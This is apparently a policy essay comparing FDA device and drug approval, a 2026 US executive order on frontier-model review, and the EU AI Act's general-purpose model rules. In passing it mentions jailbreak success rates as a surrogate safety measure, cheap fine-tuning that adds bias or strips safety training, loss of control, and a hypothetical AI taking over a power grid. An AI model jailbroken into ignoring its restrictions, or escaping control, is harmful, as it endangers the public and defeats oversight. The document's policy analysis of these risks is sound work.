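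*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation, and about 43 per cent came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be just a software fix, so these figures don't show how many patients were harmed. They also don't show that the other 890 devices work, since a company can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has found.

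*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices. The makers may have given the FDA unpublished data, but hospitals deciding whether to buy the devices could not check it.

Premise 2, that regulators found tools that work, is therefore only partly true of device review. Device review makes companies define and document their products, but it often lets them sell a product without showing that patients benefit.

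### Chatbots without a medical claim

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. The company said more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said it did not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment. A user can still upload a blood test and ask what is wrong. If the company's statement determines the product's intended use, no regulator has to review its answers before release.

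Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Congress has excluded software from the definition of a device if its maker intends it only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to disease. Another exclusion covers some software that advises health professionals, but not software that advises patients. A chatbot that explains a patient's cancer results does not clearly fit either exclusion, so whether it is a device depends on what the FDA concludes its maker intends.

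Regulation also depends on whether the FDA wants to act. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said of tools like ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He did not want to shut down an information service over one inaccurate result, but said the agency would guard against major safety concerns.

That month the FDA also loosened two policies, the first of which covers wellness products. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the agency will not enforce device rules against non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, as long as people use the results only for wellness and the product does not replace an authorised device. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* reports that a wearable loses this protection if its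 maker's claims imply a clinical use. In July 2025 the FDA had sent WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature, and Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* calls the new policy a step back from that position.

The second policy, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four criteria that software for helping professionals make decisions must meet to fall outside the device rules. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from the body, must work from ordinary medical information, must offer recommendations to a professional, and must let that professional check the reasons for them. The FDA generally treats software that gives one specific answer as failing the third criterion, but it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

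The FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) gives paired examples of software the agency would and would not regulate. The agency would leave alone a program that tells a doctor a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within 24 hours, because an urgent decision leaves the doctor little time to question the software. It would also leave alone a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis, but would regulate one that reads the image itself.

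These distinctions work for software with a fixed function. A doctor using a general model can move from a non-device use to a device use by attaching a scan or adding "in the next 24 hours" to a question. The developer could block such requests, but it would first have to recognise all the ways people might phrase them.

### Testing an open-ended device

At a November 2024 meeting on generative AI in medical devices, the FDA's advisers wanted companies to describe the underlying model, estimate how often a device produces made-up facts and how much its answers vary, and keep monitoring it after release. A company can do all this without a single measure of accuracy, but the advisers still expected it to state the intended use first.

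For the next meeting, in November 2025, the FDA described a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression. The company then wants to sell it without a prescription, later to have it diagnose depression on its own, and finally to have it treat several conditions related to sadness in people who have never seen a doctor. The FDA also asked how the answers would change for children. A trial can test the first version by measuring whether patients' depression improves, but the claim for the last version is so broad that it is hard to know whom to recruit or what to measure. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any AI device for mental health. According to MedTech Dive, speakers at the meeting also worried about unregulated chatbots, some of which falsely claimed to be therapists.

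In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which stresses that it is not policy. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the agency is considering ranking devices on two scales: how independently they act, from giving information to acting alone, and how serious a wrong output would be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asks whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes a chatbot's advice less of an instruction.

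That question is central to the loophole, but the paper is about medical devices, so its ideas would not apply to a chatbot that the FDA does not treat as a medical device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on sale were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

For products that count as devices, the FDA is considering a competency assessment loosely based on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as by running the device on real cases without letting its answers affect care. Lenz objects that these steps are mostly the usual checks under new names, and that the FDA has not explained how a company should set the passing standard for a device whose outputs vary.

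The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, has found the agency reluctant to do this in practice. That reluctance is reasonable, because monitoring would have to be much better than the present reporting system. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November but had not yet written the policy.

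### Regulating by use or by licence

One way to close the loophole is to regulate products by how people use them. If a million people a week ask a chatbot to interpret their symptoms, a regulator could treat that as the chatbot's purpose, regardless of the terms of service. The FDA can already consider how a company distributes a product.

But people also look up symptoms in search engines and library books, and few would want to require FDA approval for those. To count medical conversations, a developer would have to inspect some of its users' most private messages. It might instead refuse health questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask. Reviewing everything people ask would also bring back the problem of testing an open-ended product.

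A lighter version seems more workable. Once health use passed a threshold, the developer would have to test the most common kinds of health question with real users, as Bean and colleagues did, and report any serious harm it learned about. It would not need approval for each use. This would protect the public less than device review, but a developer could not avoid these requirements by disclaiming a medical purpose.

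Bressman, Shachar and colleagues argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* for licensing AI systems much as states license doctors. A licence could require exams and a period of supervised practice, limit the work the system may do, and be suspended. Licensing suits a general model better than device clearance does, because a licence can cover a range of work. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would go further by letting AI prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it.

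Utah began a small experiment along these lines in January 2026. A state programme that relaxes rules for AI trials allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class by itself. If they find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of such errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent. Renewal is also one of the easier parts of prescribing, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it, so success would be little evidence that AI could safely start a treatment. Utah can relax only its own rules, so federal device law still applies.

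The comparison with doctors is weakest on the points that matter most for a general model. We can infer a lot from a human candidate's exam pass because people who pass usually have other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is confused. Bean and colleagues' results show that we can't assume the same of a language model. An update can also change a model overnight, while a doctor is the same person the week after qualifying. And a fault in a widely used model reaches far more patients than one bad doctor could see.

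A regulator could address some of these problems by licensing one version of a model for a short list of tasks. But the shorter the list, the more the licence resembles the statement of intended use it was supposed to replace. The FDA's competency assessment already relies on intended use. According to Lenz, the agency would test the finished product for that use, so a developer that claimed no medical use could still avoid the assessment.

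## Proposals to approve advanced AI models as medicines are approved

People who want stricter control of AI than the device rules provide often look to the FDA's rules for new drugs, which require much more evidence. They propose that a developer should not release an advanced general-purpose model until a regulator has judged the evidence that it is safe. In 2026 the US government considered reviewing models before release, but settled on a much weaker arrangement than drug approval.

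### What gives drug approval its force

A company with a new drug usually tests it on animals first, then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes three phases of human trials. The first usually involves fewer than 100 people and is used to find a safe dose. The second involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works and what side effects it has. The third can involve 3,000 people and last four years.

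Testing in stages limits the damage a bad drug can do. If a drug harms one person in ten, a first trial of 80 people will almost certainly reveal it. A harm that affects one person in 1,000 has only an 8 per cent chance of appearing in that trial, but a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people. The FDA and the company also agree in advance on the endpoints, the outcomes that will count as success. A company that set out to prevent heart attacks can't later claim success because patients slept better.

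The company must prove that its drug is safe and effective, so missing or unclear evidence keeps the drug off the market. A regulator that relies on fines has to find and prove harm, and a rich company may just pay the fine. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that large technology firms often budget for fines. It also finds that the FDA's influence drops sharply once a product is on sale.

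Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, points to another incentive. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable one has to think about its next application. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary draft, defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. A licence that a company gets by paying a fee and filling in a form requires no experiments and has little of the same force.

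### Approving the model or its uses

The two institutes disagree about when AI should need similar approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and concluded that foundation models (its term for general-purpose models) are at least as complex as devices in the FDA's riskiest class, and more novel. It recommends requiring approval before a developer releases the base model, and a second approval for some high-risk applications. A fault in a base model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, so a regulator that waits to review the applications may catch the fault too late.

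AI Now, an American institute, finds that the FDA's approach fits applications best. A regulator reviewing a base model would have to identify all its possible harms in advance, which AI Now calls potentially intractable. It suggests that the rules for systemic risk in finance may be a better guide for base models. AI Now would still require developers to document their base models, because whoever tests an application needs to know about the model it is built on. AI Now's report takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

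Which of them is right depends on the harm. If a company builds a chatbot that advises people on insulin, a regulator can test the advice on patients, and reviewing the base model would add little. But a criminal who uses a model to break into computer networks will not apply for approval, so there is a case for requiring approval of the base model, provided that the review tests for particular dangers. A model that passed would not be "safe and effective" in the way an approved drug is.

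It is also hard to judge whether a base model is "effective", because it has no single benefit to weigh against its risks. AI Now argues that regulators should judge benefits alongside risks, as the FDA does. How much risk the FDA can accept depends on what a drug is for, since side effects that doctors accept from a cancer drug would be unacceptable in a headache pill. A regulator could weigh benefits against risks for the insulin chatbot, which is a good reason to keep this part of drug approval at the level of applications.

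### Where the analogy fits badly

Carpenter identifies several features of drug approval that AI may lack, and suggests repairs for each.

Everyone in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so reviewers can combine results from thousands of patients. AI models come in many versions, and customers create more by fine-tuning them. A technique called low-rank adaptation does this with little computation because it trains only a small set of additional numbers. If every variant counts as a new product, reviewers will have too many to examine properly and will miss some dangerous ones, but reviewing only the original means a dangerous variant can be used without any review.

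To deal with new variants of a model, Carpenter proposes a standard set of tests for base models that regulators would adapt to each variant. Repeating automated tests is much cheaper than repeating a drug trial, so a regulator could require them for every variant a company sells. The regulator could not safely exempt small changes, because Tripathy and Buckmann gave a model a strong racial bias by fine-tuning it for less than a dollar. The tests would not cover variants that people make privately from published models, because nobody submits those for testing.

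A supporter of approval might reply that AI testers don't need thousands of identical cases, because they can attack a model to find its weaknesses, much as regulators stress-test banks. Carpenter takes this reply seriously but knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product is released. Someone would also have to decide which weaknesses should stop a release, since determined attackers can find some weakness in most models.

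Drug approval also depends on having a company, the drug's sponsor, that is responsible for the trials, the manufacturing and the follow-up studies. With AI, one company may train a model, another may adapt it and thousands may use it. Carpenter hopes that rising costs will leave only a few developers, each large enough to run a compliance department. The most capable models do largely come from a few such developers. But The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* describes open Chinese models as not far behind and much cheaper. Requiring the leading American companies to get approval would delay their models, while people could still download nearly equivalent Chinese ones.

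The problem Carpenter finds most important, along with enforcement, is how to measure the harm. Suppose a drug damages the liver in two patients out of 10,000 each year, and treating each case costs $50,000 on average. If a million people take it, the regulator can expect 200 cases a year and a cost of $10 million. Carpenter writes this kind of calculation as

*X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>,

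where *N*(*t*) is the number of harmful events up to time *t* and each *Y* is the harm from one of them. In the simplest version, events occur at a steady rate *λ* and their costs are independent of that rate, so the expected total is *λt* times the average harm. Doctors have decades of records from which to estimate both numbers for liver damage. Nobody has such records for an AI system that takes over a power grid.

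The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In a worse case, which Carpenter calls deep ambiguity, they cannot complete the list. It took medicine a century or more to list what usually goes wrong with drugs.

Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models use war games, and even fiction, to work out what could go wrong. Once someone has imagined a model designing a biological weapon, testers can check whether a model is able to do it. The method does not help much with estimating how likely each harm is, but a regulator may not always need to know. The regulator could refuse any model that completes a certain dangerous task in a test, without estimating how often people would misuse it. Carpenter also warns against imposing the strictest possible rule whenever somebody can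 imagine a disaster.

He also suggests borrowing the surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the outcome people care about. The FDA approves many cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. For a model, the surrogate might be how easily testers can jailbreak it, meaning trick it into ignoring its restrictions. In one experiment Carpenter cites, an attacking model often did this in fewer than 20 attempts. But while researchers can eventually check whether tumour shrinkage predicts survival, they can't check whether the jailbreak rate predicts a catastrophe that has never happened.

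Finally, a drug trial is hard to hide because it needs patients and doctors, whereas a developer can train and test a model on its own computers. A drug that fails its trials also usually goes unused, but an unapproved model remains useful to the company, which could have it write software or run experiments, and a thief could copy it. Requiring approval only before release would not address either risk. Carpenter suggests detecting new models through purchases of computing power and energy use, and encouraging developers to monitor one another. These measures might reveal a very large training run, but not an adaptation of an existing model that needs little computing power, or what the finished model can do.

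Despite these problems, Carpenter doesn't think governments should give up on approval. American drug law developed slowly. From 1906 the government could remove bad drugs from sale, from 1938 companies needed approval for new ones, and Congress didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1962. He suggests that AI regulators could start by registering models and collecting reports of harm, then use what they learn to design stricter rules. Starting this way is sensible for harms that start small, such as bad medical advice. It is riskier for the catastrophes that make people want an approval system, and Carpenter concedes that the most severe ones might be hard to recover from.

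### The cost of delay

Some critics think approval works badly even for drugs. Patients can die while a good drug is awaiting approval, and the public rarely notices because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved. When an approved drug kills people, their families know whom to blame, so the regulator has a reason to be too cautious.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees that fund faster reviews. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), they estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

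That result is a better argument for hiring reviewers than for abolishing review, since companies still had to complete their trials. The best-known example in favor of review is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. An FDA reviewer had delayed the American application because she wanted more evidence of safety.

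Approving products early and studying them afterwards can avoid the choice between delay and danger only if the studies get done, and often they don't. A company has less reason to hurry once its product is earning money. Carpenter cites a count of the studies that companies owed on drugs approved in 2008, which found that they had completed only 26 of 85 five years later. A later analysis of drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 found that more than seven in ten commitments and reports were late.

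For AI, whether review is worth the delay depends on the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows. Suppose a new model would prevent 1,000 deaths a year by giving better medical advice, and review delays it by six months. That delay would lead to 500 deaths. Suppose the review would also catch a fault that could kill 100,000 people. If the chance of that disaster is 1 per cent, the review saves 1,000 lives on average and is worth the delay, but if the chance is 0.1 per cent, it saves only 100, fewer than the delay loses. The two sides can agree on everything else and still disagree about the review, because they can't use a record of past disasters to work out which figure is closer.

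### The American attempt of 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the review of new AI models to drug approval. An early draft of an executive order would have required review before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Later that month President Trump abandoned a draft that provided for 90 days of government access. Industry representatives had argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

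Trump signed an order on 2 June with a window of up to 30 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. The shorter window may therefore have been one of the few late changes, or the White House may have been circulating several drafts.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in the section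 on these models authorises compulsory licensing or permission before release.

In Carpenter's terms, the order includes some of the experiments but no veto. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms that the government has no authority to approve or block a launch. Of the unlimited possible harms, the order addresses only cyberattacks, for which testers can at least set a model definite tasks. This is a reasonable place to start, but a model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways. The review can also last no more than thirty days.

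Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already volunteered to submit models for review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for the centre's tests of the most powerful models to become compulsory. The Decoder points out that compulsory tests could also benefit OpenAI's business, since large companies can afford reviews more easily than small ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised the same concern about FDA-style rules and suggested lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users.

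Officials finalised the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The arrangement differs from drug approval on almost every important point.

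| | Drug approval | The 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company, using trial plans the FDA has reviewed | Government agencies, for cyber capabilities, if the developer volunteers a model |
| Who decides | The FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug | The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the developer decides whether to release them |
| What the public sees | A summary of the evidence on safety and efficacy | No published framework as of September, and a classified test |
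| What happens on failure | The drug stays off the market, though the company can submit more evidence | The order gives the government no power to stop the release |

A drug company has to produce evidence that satisfies the government. Under the order, the government produces the evidence and the developer decides what to do about it. If the agencies run out of time or can't interpret a result, the developer can go ahead, whereas the same uncertainty would keep a drug off the market.

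A developer might still hesitate to release a model after the NSA privately told it the model was dangerous, perhaps because it depends on government contracts or fears being blamed if something goes wrong. But informal pressure has its own risks. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. A developer under informal pressure also may not learn the reasons for it, whereas a drug company that the FDA turns down knows which evidence the agency found inadequate.

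Secrecy makes sense for some of the material, because a published cyber test could help attackers, or help developers train a model to pass. It is harder to justify for details of the process, such as how long reviews take, how many models the agencies have examined and what they do when they find a problem. AI Now considers producing public knowledge one of the FDA's most useful functions, since companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed evidence to sell them. Carpenter's plan to start with light rules and improve them also depends on someone learning from the results. The agencies may be learning a good deal, but outside researchers cannot check or build on what they learn.

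Later steps have put more emphasis on companies' own controls. After the voluntary accord of September, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) says that the force had started work by mid-October, when it told developers to report incidents, so its report should be due in February 2027.

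On 3 December, officials and the companies that signed the accord set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Incident reports could become the kind of record that Carpenter wants regulators to start from, if the Force collects them in a standard form and includes near misses, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends. The auditors could find dangers that a 30-day cyber review would miss. But none of the steps announced that day requires a developer to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

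## The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models

The American order of 2026 lets a developer release a model regardless of what the reviewers find. The EU AI Act doesn't require permission for release either, but the European Commission can later restrict a model or take it off the market. The Act turns practices already familiar in credit scoring, insurance pricing and medical devices into legal duties, while lawmakers wrote new rules for general-purpose models.

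### Duties that depend on the use

Under the Act, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on what it is for. One annex lists high-risk uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance. Under a separate rule, a medical device that contains or consists of AI is usually high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

The company that develops such a system, called the provider, has to manage its risks throughout its life, train and test it on suitable data, document it, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. It also has to design the system so that a person can oversee it. Bank validators would recognise most of these requirements. Some of them address the failures in the hospital and insurance cases. Providers have to state what their data are supposed to measure, which would have drawn attention to Impact Pro's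 use of cost in place of illness. The article on human oversight explicitly mentions automation bias.

The Act also helps with the problem, which American lenders face, of testing for discrimination without knowing applicants' race. A provider may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias if no other data will do, but must delete it afterwards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system on customers or patients.

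Compliance checks are weaker for finance than for medicine. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an outside assessor, so lenders assess their own credit models.

### Why lawmakers added a second track

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A developer that sold a model without naming a use could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while a small company that built a recruitment tool on the model would have to provide documents and tests that only the developer could supply. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this gap hard to ignore while Parliament and the national governments were still working on the law. They agreed on separate duties for models in December 2023.

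Developers of general-purpose models now have to write technical documentation for regulators, give information about their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties don't apply to free open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

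The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Engineers often estimate this figure as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

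### A bank that fine-tunes a model

Suppose a German bank licenses the larger of these two models and fine-tunes it on 200,000 old loan files of 2,000 tokens each to estimate an applicant's chance of default. The developer remains the provider of the model. The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it built a credit-scoring system and put it into service under its own name. The bank is also the deployer because its staff use the system to assess applicants.

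The bank could also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, but the European Commission expects this only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the compute used in the original training. Fine-tuning on the bank's 400 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold is 4 × 10²⁴, almost 17,000 times as much.

| Role | Company | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
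| Provider of the model | The developer | Documentation, information for the bank, systemic-risk duties | The Commission's AI Office |
| Provider of the high-risk system | The bank | Risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy, a design that people can oversee | The national financial supervisor |
| Deployer | The bank | Competent human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, assessing effects on people's rights | The national financial supervisor |

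The bank must assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft form for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

If the bank had bought finished scoring software, the vendor would be the provider and the bank only a deployer. The bank would take on a provider's duties if it put its own name on the software or substantially modified it. It would also take on those duties if it gave an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank that bought an assistant for summarising documents could become a provider by prompting it to rank loan applicants.

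The model's developer has to tell the bank which tasks the model is meant for, which uses the developer forbids, how to connect the model to other software, and where the training data came from. This information doesn't show how often the model is wrong about borrowers, so the bank has to test that itself. It also doesn't include the reasons that a refused applicant may be entitled to after the SCHUFA ruling.

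The bank and the developer must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the bank needs to comply. In July, the European Parliament and Council expressly included suppliers of AI models in this rule and made breaches punishable by fines.

### The newer rules came first

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the original *Article 113, EU AI Act*, the rules for listed high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As a result, the high-risk duties, which draw on decades of lending and device regulation, will start more than two years after the duties for general-purpose models, which regulators had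 barely begun to study.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A requirement such as "appropriate accuracy" has to be defined specifically for a credit model, a hiring tool and a heart monitor, and many companies need those definitions. Far fewer companies develop general-purpose models, and they can follow a single code of practice. The delay is therefore weak evidence against the value of sector experience, but it shows how much work remains after lawmakers agree on principles. Existing lending, privacy and medical device laws apply in the meantime.

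High-risk systems already in use when the duties start will generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If the bank launches its system in November 2027, it could score borrowers for years without meeting the new requirements, and it would have a reason to put off improvements. But if the developer retires the model, replacing it could count as a significant change and end the exemption.

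The Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

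According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. As of early December, the only reported steps were requests for information. The Commission had not announced a fine or a recall, so nobody yet knows how it will use its stronger powers.

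### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it is only loosely related to the harm the model can do. Wang and colleagues argue that compute thresholds miss harmful systems that need little compute, such as misinformation bots, and include harmless systems, such as climate models. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

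Companies may also redesign a product to escape a technical rule. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be just as risky. Similarly, the developer in the example could stop training at 15 trillion tokens to avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

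The Act answers some of these objections. A model that only forecasts the weather or simulates the climate doesn't count as general-purpose. The Commission can designate a capable model that stays below the threshold, and it has to adjust the threshold when the technology changes. For the lower threshold for what counts as general-purpose, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". But developers can estimate compute fairly easily, and the Commission doesn't yet know of a better measure.

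The threshold is also easier to defend because the developer of a model above it has to look for dangers and report what it finds, but the model is not banned or declared dangerous. Banks similarly use rough signs of importance to decide which models their validators should examine closely. A crude filter is good enough for this if somebody corrects its mistakes, so the defence depends on the Commission noticing capable models that fall below the threshold.

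Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort, for severe risks that rules about how AI is used cannot practically address. The risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon fits this description fairly well.

The one-third rule for fine-tuning is harder to defend. Tripathy and Buckmann's fine-tuning experiment, which used little compute, showed that compute is a very poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. This makes little difference to the German bank, which is responsible for its credit-scoring system anyway. It matters more if a company removes a model's safety training and publishes the modified model. Removing the training can also take very little compute, and the company may not be responsible for any high-risk use.

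Any threshold also depends on developers reporting their figures honestly. An open letter summarised by Uuk calls for the EU to verify developers' compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. etailment reports that the Commission is building its own environments for testing advanced models. These could help it check a developer's test results, but they won't show how much compute the developer used in training.

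### Responsibility between the developer and the bank

The other main criticism is that duties get lost when several companies contribute to a system. The developer of a task-specific system often worked closely with the customer, and both knew what the system was for, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses. Wang and colleagues add that once another company has fine-tuned the model, it may be impossible to separate the two companies' work. Suppose the bank's system underrates self-employed applicants. The cause might be the developer's training text, the bank's loan files, the prompt or a combination, and a court could spend years finding out which.

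The Act avoids part of this difficulty by making the bank responsible as the provider of the credit-scoring system. The financial supervisor can require the bank to fix the system without first proving who caused the fault. However, this puts the duty on the company that knows less about the model. The bank can check its own loan files for errors and gaps, but not the 20 trillion tokens the developer used to train the model.

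The written agreement is supposed to make up for this. The European Parliament and Council also set duties for a vendor whose customer turns its product into a high-risk system. The vendor must share enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and how the product fails, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the vendor has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The vendor of the document assistant could therefore avoid them with a sentence in its terms of service, much as the developer of a chatbot may avoid device review by disclaiming a medical purpose.

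The rule on written agreements has no such exemption. But a developer can refuse to license its model for credit scoring, and the bank would then have to find another model or give up the project.

Supervision is similarly divided between the AI Office, which oversees the developer, and the financial supervisor, which oversees the bank. In July lawmakers put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include financial institutions' systems and regulated products such as medical devices. This leaves credit scoring with officials who understand lending. If they need facts about the underlying model, they can ask the AI Office to request them from the developer. This may be slow, but it lets them trace a fault beyond the bank.

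## Objections to transfer, and the replies

Wang and colleagues list four differences that make general-purpose AI harder to regulate than task-specific AI. They say that a general model is a poor target for regulation, has no fixed task to evaluate, raises legal problems that task-specific systems rarely did, and blurs responsibility. The German bank, for example, may be unable to separate its own mistakes from the developer's.

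### What the four differences limit

Software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or screens tenants helps someone make decisions about people. These uses raise much the same worries about fairness, explanation and accountability, so lawmakers can write one set of rules for all of them. A general model can do these jobs, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and write software, which raise worries about unsuitable content, leaked client secrets and security holes. A rule that covers all these uses has to rely on what they have in common, which is usually something technical, such as the size of the model. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance.

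Lawmakers can also make the opposite mistake of applying a rule suited to narrow AI to general-purpose systems. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors on a scorecard, but a language model has no comparable list to disclose.

Wang and colleagues criticise the evaluation requirement in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They argue that testing the model alone is not enough, because harm depends partly on how other companies adapt the model and how people use it. This objection is strong against a general verdict that a model is safe, but weaker for a danger such as breaking into computer networks, because testers can watch the model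 attempt the harmful task.

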